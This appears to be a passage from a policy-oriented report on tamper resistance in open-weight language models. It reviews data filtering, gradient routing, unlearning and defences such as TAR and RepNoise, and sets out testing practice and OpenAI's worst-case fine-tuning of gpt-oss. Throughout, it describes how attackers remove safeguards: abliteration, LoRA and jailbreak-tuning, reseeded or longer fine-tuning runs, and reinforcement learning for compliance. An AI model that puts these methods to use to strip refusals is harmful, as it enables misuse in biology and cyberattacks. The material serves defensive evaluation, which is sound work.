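This barrier still costs little to overcome. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50, and that undoing the filter costs under $100 for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning.

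An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered ones. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them when supplied, and a model with a search tool could fetch the missing text. The team adds that such a model may give its user little extra help, since a person could run the same search. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts and worked well in combination with filtering, but no defence survived fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

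### A challenge to the Deep Ignorance result

The resistance may also be weaker than it first appeared. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the published Deep Ignorance models again in a short test of 293 training updates. At first the filtered model learned more slowly, as expected, and reached 58.5 per cent on the training questions against 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model. After a change to its weights that took little compute and left its answers the same, the filtered model reached 69.3 per cent.

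They use a very small example to explain why ignorance need not slow relearning. Suppose that X is either 1 or −1, that the right answer is always X, and that a model computes aX. With a = 0, the model always outputs zero and reveals nothing about the right answer. Its loss is

L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

The gradient at a = 0 is −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves a to 1. In that step, the model goes from containing no information about the answer to always being right. Similarly, a language model trained on filtered data could lack the facts about a virus but have the general biology it needs to learn them quickly.

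The argument shows that a model's lack of dangerous knowledge is no guarantee by itself, but the experiment is less conclusive. On questions outside the training set, the altered filtered model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60 per cent, so filtering may still help, although three runs are too few to be sure. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, which was far smaller than the original 10,000 steps. Until someone repeats the longer attack with the same change, a developer should treat the original figure as the best case.

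### Finer filters and larger models

Filtering whole documents is crude, because an otherwise harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences, and a document that is removed may be mostly useful. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used a classifier to mark tokens on the unwanted subject, then either had the model skip those tokens when learning or replaced them with a placeholder. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show much ability in dangerous subjects.

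They measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, could be matched using about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train it. With filtering of whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Undoing token filtering also took about ten times as much fine-tuning as undoing a leading unlearning method.

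Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. A developer might have feared that a model has to understand a danger to refuse it. Filtering and refusal training can therefore work together, at least for a body of knowledge like medicine.

Filtering seems to have a larger effect on larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects but stayed small elsewhere. The researchers suggest that small models learn mostly the general patterns of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models learn more from specialist text and so lose more without it.

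The largest open-weight models have more than a hundred times as many weights as any model in these experiments, and outsiders know little about how their developers filter training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the documents published with models still often omit how much data the developer filtered. An assessor can conclude very little from a developer's statement alone that it filtered its data.

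### Between unlearning and filtering

Filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, and it depends on a classifier that will miss some documents. Two other approaches are meant to give similar protection.

Lee and colleagues start with a model that has gone through ordinary unlearning and train a fresh network, with random weights, to imitate its answers, a process called distillation. The old model's weights still hold the dangerous knowledge, but its answers don't reveal it, so the new network has no way to learn it. Because training a fresh network takes a lot of computation, they also propose adding random noise to a copy of the unlearned model, which destroys part of what it holds, and then repairing the copy by training it to imitate the unlearned model. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones and would only have to add unlearning beforehand.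 However, O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments covered only small models, with at most 500 million weights, and attacks of at most 500 steps.

Gradient routing confines chosen knowledge to weights that the developer can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Gradient Routing*, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version at Anthropic called selective gradient masking. They set aside a small part of every layer, r, for the unwanted subject and use the remaining weights, k, for everything else. If g is the gradient and η the learning rate, training follows these rules:

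- On text that the classifier flags, r ← r − ηgᵣ, and k does not change.
- On text that is clearly harmless, the model runs with r set to zero, and k ← k − ηgₖ.
- On all other text, both r and k change in the usual way.

Before release, the developer sets r to zero for good.

This method works well even when the classifier misses some dangerous text. Once r has begun to specialise in a subject, even unflagged text on that subject mostly changes r. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unflagged. After they deleted r, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unflagged amount.

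They then removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to restore it, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 after RMU. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability.

Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to several subjects at once and to models with 5 billion weights, where it performed much like filtering. When half of the training data had no labels, gradient routing removed the unwanted subjects considerably better than filtering did. A developer could use this method to train one model, publish it without its virology weights, and keep the complete version for approved researchers.

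Suppression during pretraining combines filtering with a form of unlearning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of fine-tuning it took to match the performance of an unfiltered model.

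| Safeguard | Biology, 254 million weights (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1.03 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 | 0.15, applied to a filtered model |
| Filtering documents | 85 to 92 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | – | 0.23 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 | – |
| Filtering with suppression | – | 2.09 |

The two columns use different texts and measures, so only figures in the same column are comparable. In the medical experiment, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning an attacker needed by about 20, and this advantage grew with model size. Filtering alone became no harder to undo as the models grew. Even the best figure is only about 0.01 per cent of the tokens used in pretraining.

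### Which dangers filtering can cover

All these methods suit dangers that depend on specialised facts. Parts of biology fit, because knowledge of how to alter a particular virus comes from a fairly small body of technical writing, and a model can be useful to nearly everyone without it. The methods also remove some useful knowledge. Filtering out medicine made Glarou and Jaggi's models somewhat worse at biology, and vaccine researchers would be the first to notice such gaps.

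Cyberattack skill is much harder to keep out. A programmer who repairs a flaw and an attacker who exploits it need to understand the same code. A developer could remove hacking manuals and published exploits from the training data, but the ability to read code and notice mistakes comes from ordinary programming, which is one of the main uses of these models. A model that can run programs may also find missing details by trial and error.

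Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects they removed, but they trained and tested on research papers about it, scoring each model by how well it predicted such papers. That score doesn't show whether the model would be worse at breaking into a computer. They acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible where wanted and unwanted abilities overlap. Filtering is therefore least likely to help with hacking, where the latest open-weight models already cause concern.

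Filtering also does little to prevent misuse that needs no special knowledge. A model that can write good business letters can also write fraudulent ones, and the same is true of harassment and propaganda. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents, and propensities, such as a willingness to be abusive. They note that in earlier work, models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A developer whose pledge covers fraud or harassment therefore still has to rely on refusals, which are easy to remove.

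Even in biology, a model might work out some of the missing facts from harmless material. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how the answer changes as models grow.

### Teaching the missing facts again

An attacker who has the missing material can add it back by fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues studied this in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text and which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations. They trained models of up to 3 billion weights without viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. It cost more for larger models, but only 47 to 79 dollars for the largest.

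Viral sequences are mostly public, so an attacker could easily find them. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data for language models to be much harder to obtain. WMDP and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to create, and they contain only fairly harmless material related to dangerous knowledge. To compile truly dangerous instructions, experts would have to find and vet the documents and fill gaps that nobody has written about. Someone without that expertise could not tell whether the retrained model was giving good advice.

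This is a serious reply, and it identifies the main advantage of filtering over refusal training. Undoing either takes little computing time, but an attacker can remove refusals with a few examples of compliance, whereas undoing a filter requires supplying the missing knowledge. The reply is weaker when the filtered material is already published, because the attacker only has to collect it. The 200,000 dollars also paid for writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the danger of the resulting model.

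A trained virologist could assemble the data to teach a model what was filtered out, but she would gain little because she already knows it. A novice would gain a great deal but can't choose the papers, so filtering should hold up well against novices working alone. As with refusals, it protects much less once a single expert publishes an altered copy.

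## Testing whether a safeguard survives tampering

Most figures for tamper resistance come from the people who designed the safeguard, and several have fallen sharply when others repeated the test. An assessor who reads that a model withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning therefore needs to know how the testers got that number. The best guide to what can go wrong comes from Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google, who re-tested two safeguards, TAR and RepNoise. TAR rehearses attacks during training, and RepNoise turns a model's internal representations of harmful text into noise. Qi and Wei's team attacked the models that the safeguards' designers had published, mostly with the designers' own methods, and turned the problems they found into a checklist.

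### State what the attacker may do

Someone who has a model's weights can alter them in countless ways, and no test covers them all. Qi, Wei and colleagues want claims about AI safeguards to be as narrow as the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A usable claim about an AI safeguard would specify the kinds of tampering it covers, how long the attacker can train the model, and how much data and skill the attacker has.

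The developers of TAR and RepNoise limited their claims to fine-tuning, which leaves out attacks that involve no training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two well-known attacks of this kind on TAR and on SEAM, the defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. One was abliteration, which the Paris Declaration mentions. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model protected by SEAM, abliteration raised the success rate of harmful requests from at most 2 per cent to between 73 and 96 per cent, depending on the set of requests. TAR held up better, with rates of 26, 33 and 62 per cent.

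These rates favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues counted the attack as successful on a request if any of its 96 variants worked. With only one variant, chosen in advance, the success rate on one set of requests was still 58 per cent for SEAM but only 6 per cent for TAR, barely above TAR's rate before the attack.

Both defences rest on the assumption that an attacker has to train harmful behaviour into the model, but the model already has much of the ability from pretraining. Kuo and colleagues found that three other defences, including RepNoise, were also vulnerable. They then added simulated abliteration to TAR's training. Fine-tuning succeeded against the combined defence 43 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent against the unprotected model. Abliteration succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar weaknesses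 in three other small models, one of which had safety built in from pretraining onwards. It recommends testing prompts, internal activations and weights before any release.

A developer that has tested only fine-tuning can therefore claim resistance to fine-tuning, but not to tampering in general.

### Attack in many ways

Even an attacker who only uses fine-tuning has many methods to choose from, and a defence that stops most of them may still fail against one. The first TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues point out that in the biology tests 20 of the 28 used the same data with different settings, and only two used LoRA. Both LoRA attacks succeeded. An average almost hides such a failure. If 26 attacks left a model at 25 per cent on a test and two raised it to 65 per cent, the average would be 28 per cent, which looks like near-complete protection even though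 an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

Small changes to the other attacks also mattered. One attack on TAR that sometimes failed became reliable after a slight change to its training schedule. The re-testers found that the first few training steps on a TAR model produced enormous gradients, which disrupted the weights and made the attack fail. A steadier start avoided this, so part of TAR's apparent strength came from a poorly tuned attack. They recommend that testers study how a defence works and design an attack against it, since a determined opponent would do the same.

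Even the choice of software affected the results. The RepNoise team had written its own training program, but when Qi, Wei and colleagues ran the same attacks with a widely used one, RepNoise gave about as little protection as ordinary refusal training.

Testers should also try fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful requests. Training the TAR model on the ordinary texts it was meant to retain brought back much of its hazardous biology knowledge, which had evidently stayed in the weights.

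Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make broad testing routine. It has nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, as an ordinary user might. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples: one updates all the weights, one uses LoRA, one uses French translations, and three use different kinds of jailbreak-tuning. The last disturbs the model's internal representation of the request without changing the weights. For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose later ones. The attack on internal representations ran with fixed settings because each run took seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

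One kind of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack for 14 of the 21 models. Testing with only that attack would have missed the worst result for the other seven.

Hossain and colleagues also showed how a weak test can make a defence look stronger than it is. They tuned a defence called Booster to resist a mild attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. On a Qwen3 model, Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. They also tuned a version of TAR this way, and it improved on one model. But under the full-strength attack, every version of both defences had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. The mild test still has some value, because a careless user might well have a little harmful material in a large dataset, but it doesn't show whether a safeguard survives a deliberate attempt to remove it.

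### Measure harm and ability together

Because an attacker wants a model that is both compliant and capable, testers need one measure of harmfulness and another of general ability.

StrongREJECT, the harmfulness measure in TamperBench, uses another language model as a judge. The judge decides whether an answer is a refusal and grades how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

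score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are the grades for specificity and convincingness. After malicious attacks, the ordinary 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model refused 10 per cent of requests and averaged 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Putting these figures into the formula gives about 0.85, which matches the model's reported score.

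To measure general ability, Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They allowed a model to lose at most a tenth of its original score, so one that started at 45 per cent had to keep at least 40.5. Without this limit, the most harmful version of one Qwen3 model fell from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro. It complied readily but would have been a poor assistant for any purpose. Small models' harmfulness scores can also mislead. The smallest Qwen3 base model refused about as rarely as the 8-billion-weight one, but scored lower for harmfulness because its answers were worse.

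The 21 models, whose worst scores all exceeded 0.74 with the limit in place, included five versions of the Llama 3 chat model with extra defences, each published by the defence's own developers:

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Result after malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Worst score 0.88; refused 10 per cent of requests |
| CRL | Groups harmful requests together in the model's activations | Worst score 0.87 |
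| RR (circuit breaking) | Scrambles activations on harmful text | Refused about as rarely as the undefended model |
| LAT | Trains the model while disturbing its activations | Refused about as rarely as the undefended model |
| ReFAT | Rehearses the suppression of refusals | Refused about as rarely as the undefended model |
| TAR | Rehearses harmful fine-tuning | Worst score 0.76; refused 38 per cent of requests |

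CRL did reduce the damage from harmless fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 against 0.35 for the undefended model. TAR was the only one of the five defences that made refusals noticeably more durable, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against 45 per cent for the ordinary model. It lost some marks because it often wrote out an answer without giving its letter, but more lenient marking raised its score only to 24 per cent. A test that measured only harmfulness would have missed this loss and made TAR look clearly better than the other defences.

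Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, yet those models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious attacks. Most of the other defences barely changed the harmfulness scores.

The choice of judge can also change the results. When the team scored the same answers with a smaller judge, the TAR model averaged 0.41 across malicious attacks and the ordinary model 0.76, a gap of 0.35. With the main judge, the two models' worst scores differed by only 0.12. A developer that reports only one judge's scores may have picked the judge that made its safeguard look better.

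The way testers ask the questions can also affect the result. The first published TAR model scored about 25 per cent on hazardous biology, no better than guessing, when testers recorded the answer letter it ranked highest. Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format, let it reply freely and had people mark the replies. Its score rose above 45 per cent without any change to the weights. The corrected TAR model no longer had this weakness, but it had two side effects that a narrow set of tests would have missed. It had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions, and it answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

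### Keep training

A defence that holds for 500 training steps may fail at 1,000, and an attacker with the weights can keep training after seeing the first result. Zloczower and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who simply trains for longer. They applied six defences to each of four chat models (two Llama models, a Qwen3 model and Zephyr), each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned every protected model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the data three times, for 3,375 steps in all. They did this at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the four unprotected models in the same way for comparison.

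The researchers measured harmfulness on 1,000 new requests and general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions at 21 points in each run. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, it rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the unprotected models.

After three passes at the highest learning rate, the six protected versions of one Llama model scored between 0.515 and 0.527. The unprotected model scored 0.528, so the defences had made almost no difference. These scores come from different requests than TamperBench's and from a judge that averages over five possible grades, so they are not evidence that these models were safer than the ones that scored 0.88 in TamperBench.

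A rise in harmfulness did not always give the attacker a useful model. The table shows four contrasting cases at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
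| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine failed, since the attacked model was both more harmful and more capable than the one released. CTRAP is designed to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's abilities, but the attack lowered the model's score by only about an eighth. VAA, which trains a model to stay safe when its weights change slightly, worked better. On Qwen3, the attacked model scored little better than chance.

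VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception to the general pattern, and it held at all three learning rates. However, the protected model was much weaker from the start, scoring 0.425 for ability compared with 0.664 for the unprotected one. Few developers would publish a model that much weaker. The result still shows that a defence can hold through a fairly long attack, at least in one case.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one random seed and one harmful dataset, and they did not test TAR, RepNoise or SEAM. They report that all 72 models became more harmful, though some of the rises were very small. But the average rise of 0.372 would be hard to explain as chance, and they used an ordinary attack that they had not tailored to any defence.

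They recommend plotting harmfulness against the length of the attack instead of reporting only the final result. A related check from earlier security research is to double the length and see whether the attack does better. If it does, the original test was too short.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, turn the whole curve into a single number. They multiply safety s by capability c at each point in the attack and take the area under the resulting curve:

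R = ∫₀¹ s(t) c(t) dt

Time t runs from 0 at the start of the attack to 1 at the end. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong. A model that stays safe for 400 of 500 steps scores higher than one that fails at step 50, and a safe but useless model scores low. TAR came last of the eleven models tested, with 0.145, because its capability collapsed. The LAT version of Llama 3 scored 0.321 and an ordinary model from a slightly later Llama version scored 0.316, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 100 questions per test.

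A single average score is convenient for comparing defences but less suitable for judging a pledge, because an attacker can save copies of the model throughout the attack and keep the best one. A defence could score well on average even if the model is both dangerous and capable at one point in the attack.

### Repeat every attack

Changing the random seed, and with it the order of the training examples, can decide whether an attack works.

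The original RepNoise tests presented the training examples in a fixed order. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the tests five times, shuffling the examples but changing nothing else. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR. According to the first TAR paper, two of these had failed completely and the third had raised the score on hazardous biology to about 45 per cent. In the repeats, the most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60 per cent, close to the model's score before TAR.

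Rosati and colleagues knew that RepNoise was sensitive to the seed. They report in an appendix that it survived three passes through the attack data with one seed but failed after one pass with another. They used a single standard seed throughout the main paper and gave no averages, because the results varied so much. The appendix also reports that a more aggressive version of the same attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.74. They were candid about this, but someone who read only the main results would not have known it.

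The choice of seed can also change which of two defences does better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) introduces a defence called BECON, which did worse than RepNoise in two of the paper's tests. The researchers then repeated both tests with two more seeds. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
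| Longer attack | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| Longer attack | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Different learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Different learning rate | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

RepNoise did better than BECON in both tests with the first seed and worse in both with every other seed. In the second test, their average scores are nearly equal. But an attacker keeps the best of several attempts, so the highest score matters most, and by that measure BECON is better in both tests.

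Suppose that each run of an attack has a probability p of succeeding. The chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run of an attack has a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67 per cent in five runs and 89 per cent in ten. A run costs a few dollars or tens of dollars, so most attackers could afford ten. A few failed attacks are also weak evidence that a safeguard is robust. If five runs all fail, the success rate per run could still be as high as 45 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent takes about 30 failures in a row.

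Tamirisa and colleagues now average three runs per attack, which is better than relying on one. But three runs are still few, and the worst result would be more informative than the average.

### Give the model to outsiders

Designers can follow every step so far and still overestimate their defence. They tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they built it, and they have little reason to look for others once those fail. They can also make honest mistakes. The TAR team discovered the software bug behind its original results only after outsiders questioned those results.

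Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the most that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred, according to Hossain and colleagues' summary of a review of open problems by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues. The gap is at least tenfold for some claims. An assessor who has only a developer's own figure should allow for a similar drop. The 10,000 steps reported for filtered training data were also the original team's own result, and one short re-test has already weakened it.

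Outsiders can also test a defence unfairly, especially if they rebuild it badly. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from RSN-Tune, either in their own version or when they ran the original code. When CTRL made a model less capable, they traced the loss to the training data, because ordinary training on the same data did similar damage. These checks make their results more credible. It is safer still to attack the exact model the developer intends to publish, as they did with the five defended Llama models and as Qi, Wei and colleagues did with TAR and RepNoise.

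A company that has pledged to implement safeguards has to get them tested by outsiders before release, because it can't recall the weights once they are published. Tamirisa and colleagues, by contrast, could correct their paper after the re-test.

### Small models

Nearly all this evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, apart from TamperBench's few tests at 32 and 70 billion.

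An attack costs the price of each training step multiplied by the number of steps. Each step costs more on a larger model, but it is unknown whether a larger model also takes more steps to attack, and the answer may differ between safeguards. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls this a crucial question for safeguards in general, and its author knew of no rigorous study of it.

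The limited evidence does not suggest that safeguards resist tampering better on larger models. Dahlgren and Muhamed found no link between the number of weights and their measure of resistance. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, abliteration succeeded against SEAM 38 per cent of the time on a model with 1 billion weights and 73 per cent on one with 8 billion. But the larger model has more layers, so the attackers had more variants to try on it. A developer of a trillion-weight model can't rely on a resistance figure from a small one and would have to pay for its own tests.

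### The attacker moves last

Zloczower and colleagues attribute their results to the order in which the developer and attacker act. The developer commits to a defence before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. An attacker who keeps training should therefore get past any defence built for a limited attack.

This must be right in one sense, because anyone with enough money can get around any safeguard by training a new model from scratch without it. But the argument about timing does not rule out a safeguard that costs nearly as much to remove as a new model costs to train.

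Cipher designers also move first. They publish a method, and attackers then have decades to study it. Some ciphers have lasted anyway, because making the key one bit longer adds almost no work for the user but doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Nobody has found a comparable advantage for model weights. TAR's training ran 750 simulated attacks of 64 steps each, or 48,000 steps in total, and produced reliable resistance to attacks of about 500 steps, which is almost a hundred simulated steps for each step resisted.

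The record of a related field is also discouraging. For about a decade, researchers have tried to protect image classifiers against pictures subtly altered to fool them. Others have repeatedly broken the published defences, often with small changes to known attacks, and Qi, Wei and colleagues note that this still happens regularly. They hope that work on open-weight models will go better, and say it is possible that improved versions of TAR and RepNoise will last longer.

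Lasting resistance is therefore unproven, but it hasn't been shown to be impossible. The mathematical proof against defences that slow training covers only that class, and the experiments cover particular defences on small models. A developer that promised durable refusals today would be promising something that nobody has demonstrated, and would have to show that it works. Testing can't fully establish that, because every test ends at some point. In Zloczower and colleagues' experiments, VAA was the exception and kept Zephyr's harmfulness low for 3,375 steps, but they don't know what a longer attack would have done.

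## Meeting the duty without a lasting safeguard

A developer that can't show its safeguards will last can assume they won't, and decide on that basis whether to publish the model. This assumption is reasonable because *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published that November, describes technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature and cites research that used fewer than 100 examples to reverse tamper-resistant training.

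The resulting rule is to count the published safeguards as zero and release the weights only if the remaining risk is acceptable. This puts the risk reading of a pledge into practice. To apply it, a developer needs a worst-case capability test, in which its own staff remove the model's safeguards, train it for harm and measure how dangerous it has become. The quantity they are after is

c\* = max c(a(θ)), over all attacks a within the attack budget

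Here θ is again the model's weights, and c(a(θ)) is the altered model's score on a test of dangerous ability. The developer publishes if c\* is below a threshold T.

Testers can try only some of the possible attacks, so the highest score they reach may be lower than c\*. An unskilled team may therefore wrongly conclude that its own model is safe. The test is informative only if the testers are at least as skilled and well equipped as the attackers they are concerned about.

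### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object to the usual practice of reporting how often a new model refuses harmful requests, because this measures only the version the developer releases. In their own tests, the released model scored zero on one set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it for harmful use, it scored above their 20 per cent estimate for human experts.

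OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. That budget is at least 5,000 times the $200 that was enough to remove the refusals from Llama 2-Chat. The researchers retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models, gpt-oss-120b, with the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models.

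First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. For biology, they then trained it further on specialist problems and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, in an environment where it could run programs and search the web.

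The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats.

For the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. For the second, they compared the altered model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three leading open-weight models of the time.

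| Test of the altered gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how about biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
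| Four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The training raised several biology scores considerably, although the model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It made almost no difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

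OpenAI published the weights after its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even with this training. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

gpt-oss passed because its capabilities were limited, and very little of this result depended on a safeguard. OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. But once both models had lost their refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on the biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. This is evidence against OpenAI's mild filtering but not against filtering in general, since the much stricter filtering in the Deep Ignorance experiments had a clear effect.

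### How far to trust the result

gpt-oss-120b passed by a thin margin. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model on unwritten biological know-how, and that training it for harm then took it slightly past o3. In July 2025, less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that it treated as High in biology and that would therefore have failed the same test.

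Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the danger because their specialist training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the documents that the filter had removed. Their comparison with other open-weight models, however, probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because they trained gpt-oss for harm but left the other models as they were.

The result also becomes less reliable over time, because attackers in December 2026 can apply better training methods and tools to the same gpt-oss weights, and OpenAI can't undo the release. An assessor should therefore want a margin below the threshold that allows for some years of progress, but the gpt-oss study doesn't estimate how large that margin should be.

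Still, the study answers the right question, and an outsider can learn far more from it than from a refusal rate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which mostly reflects the state of the field in 2025, identifies no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### Other developers' release rules

Z.ai has since moved towards the same rule. In the framework it wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026, Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step. They also want action to be triggered at lower capability levels for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a host's filters and access limits reduce some of the risk. Besides the model's capabilities, they would consider who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could cope. They still list safety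 training as a mitigation after release, but a developer that follows their testing advice can't rely on it to pass those tests. They give no numerical threshold for open-weight models and note that nobody else has set one.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 before the framework, so the model is not a fair test of it, but it does illustrate the risk. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that in tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts and complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone. The Z.ai framework would have the developer discover such problems before its next release.

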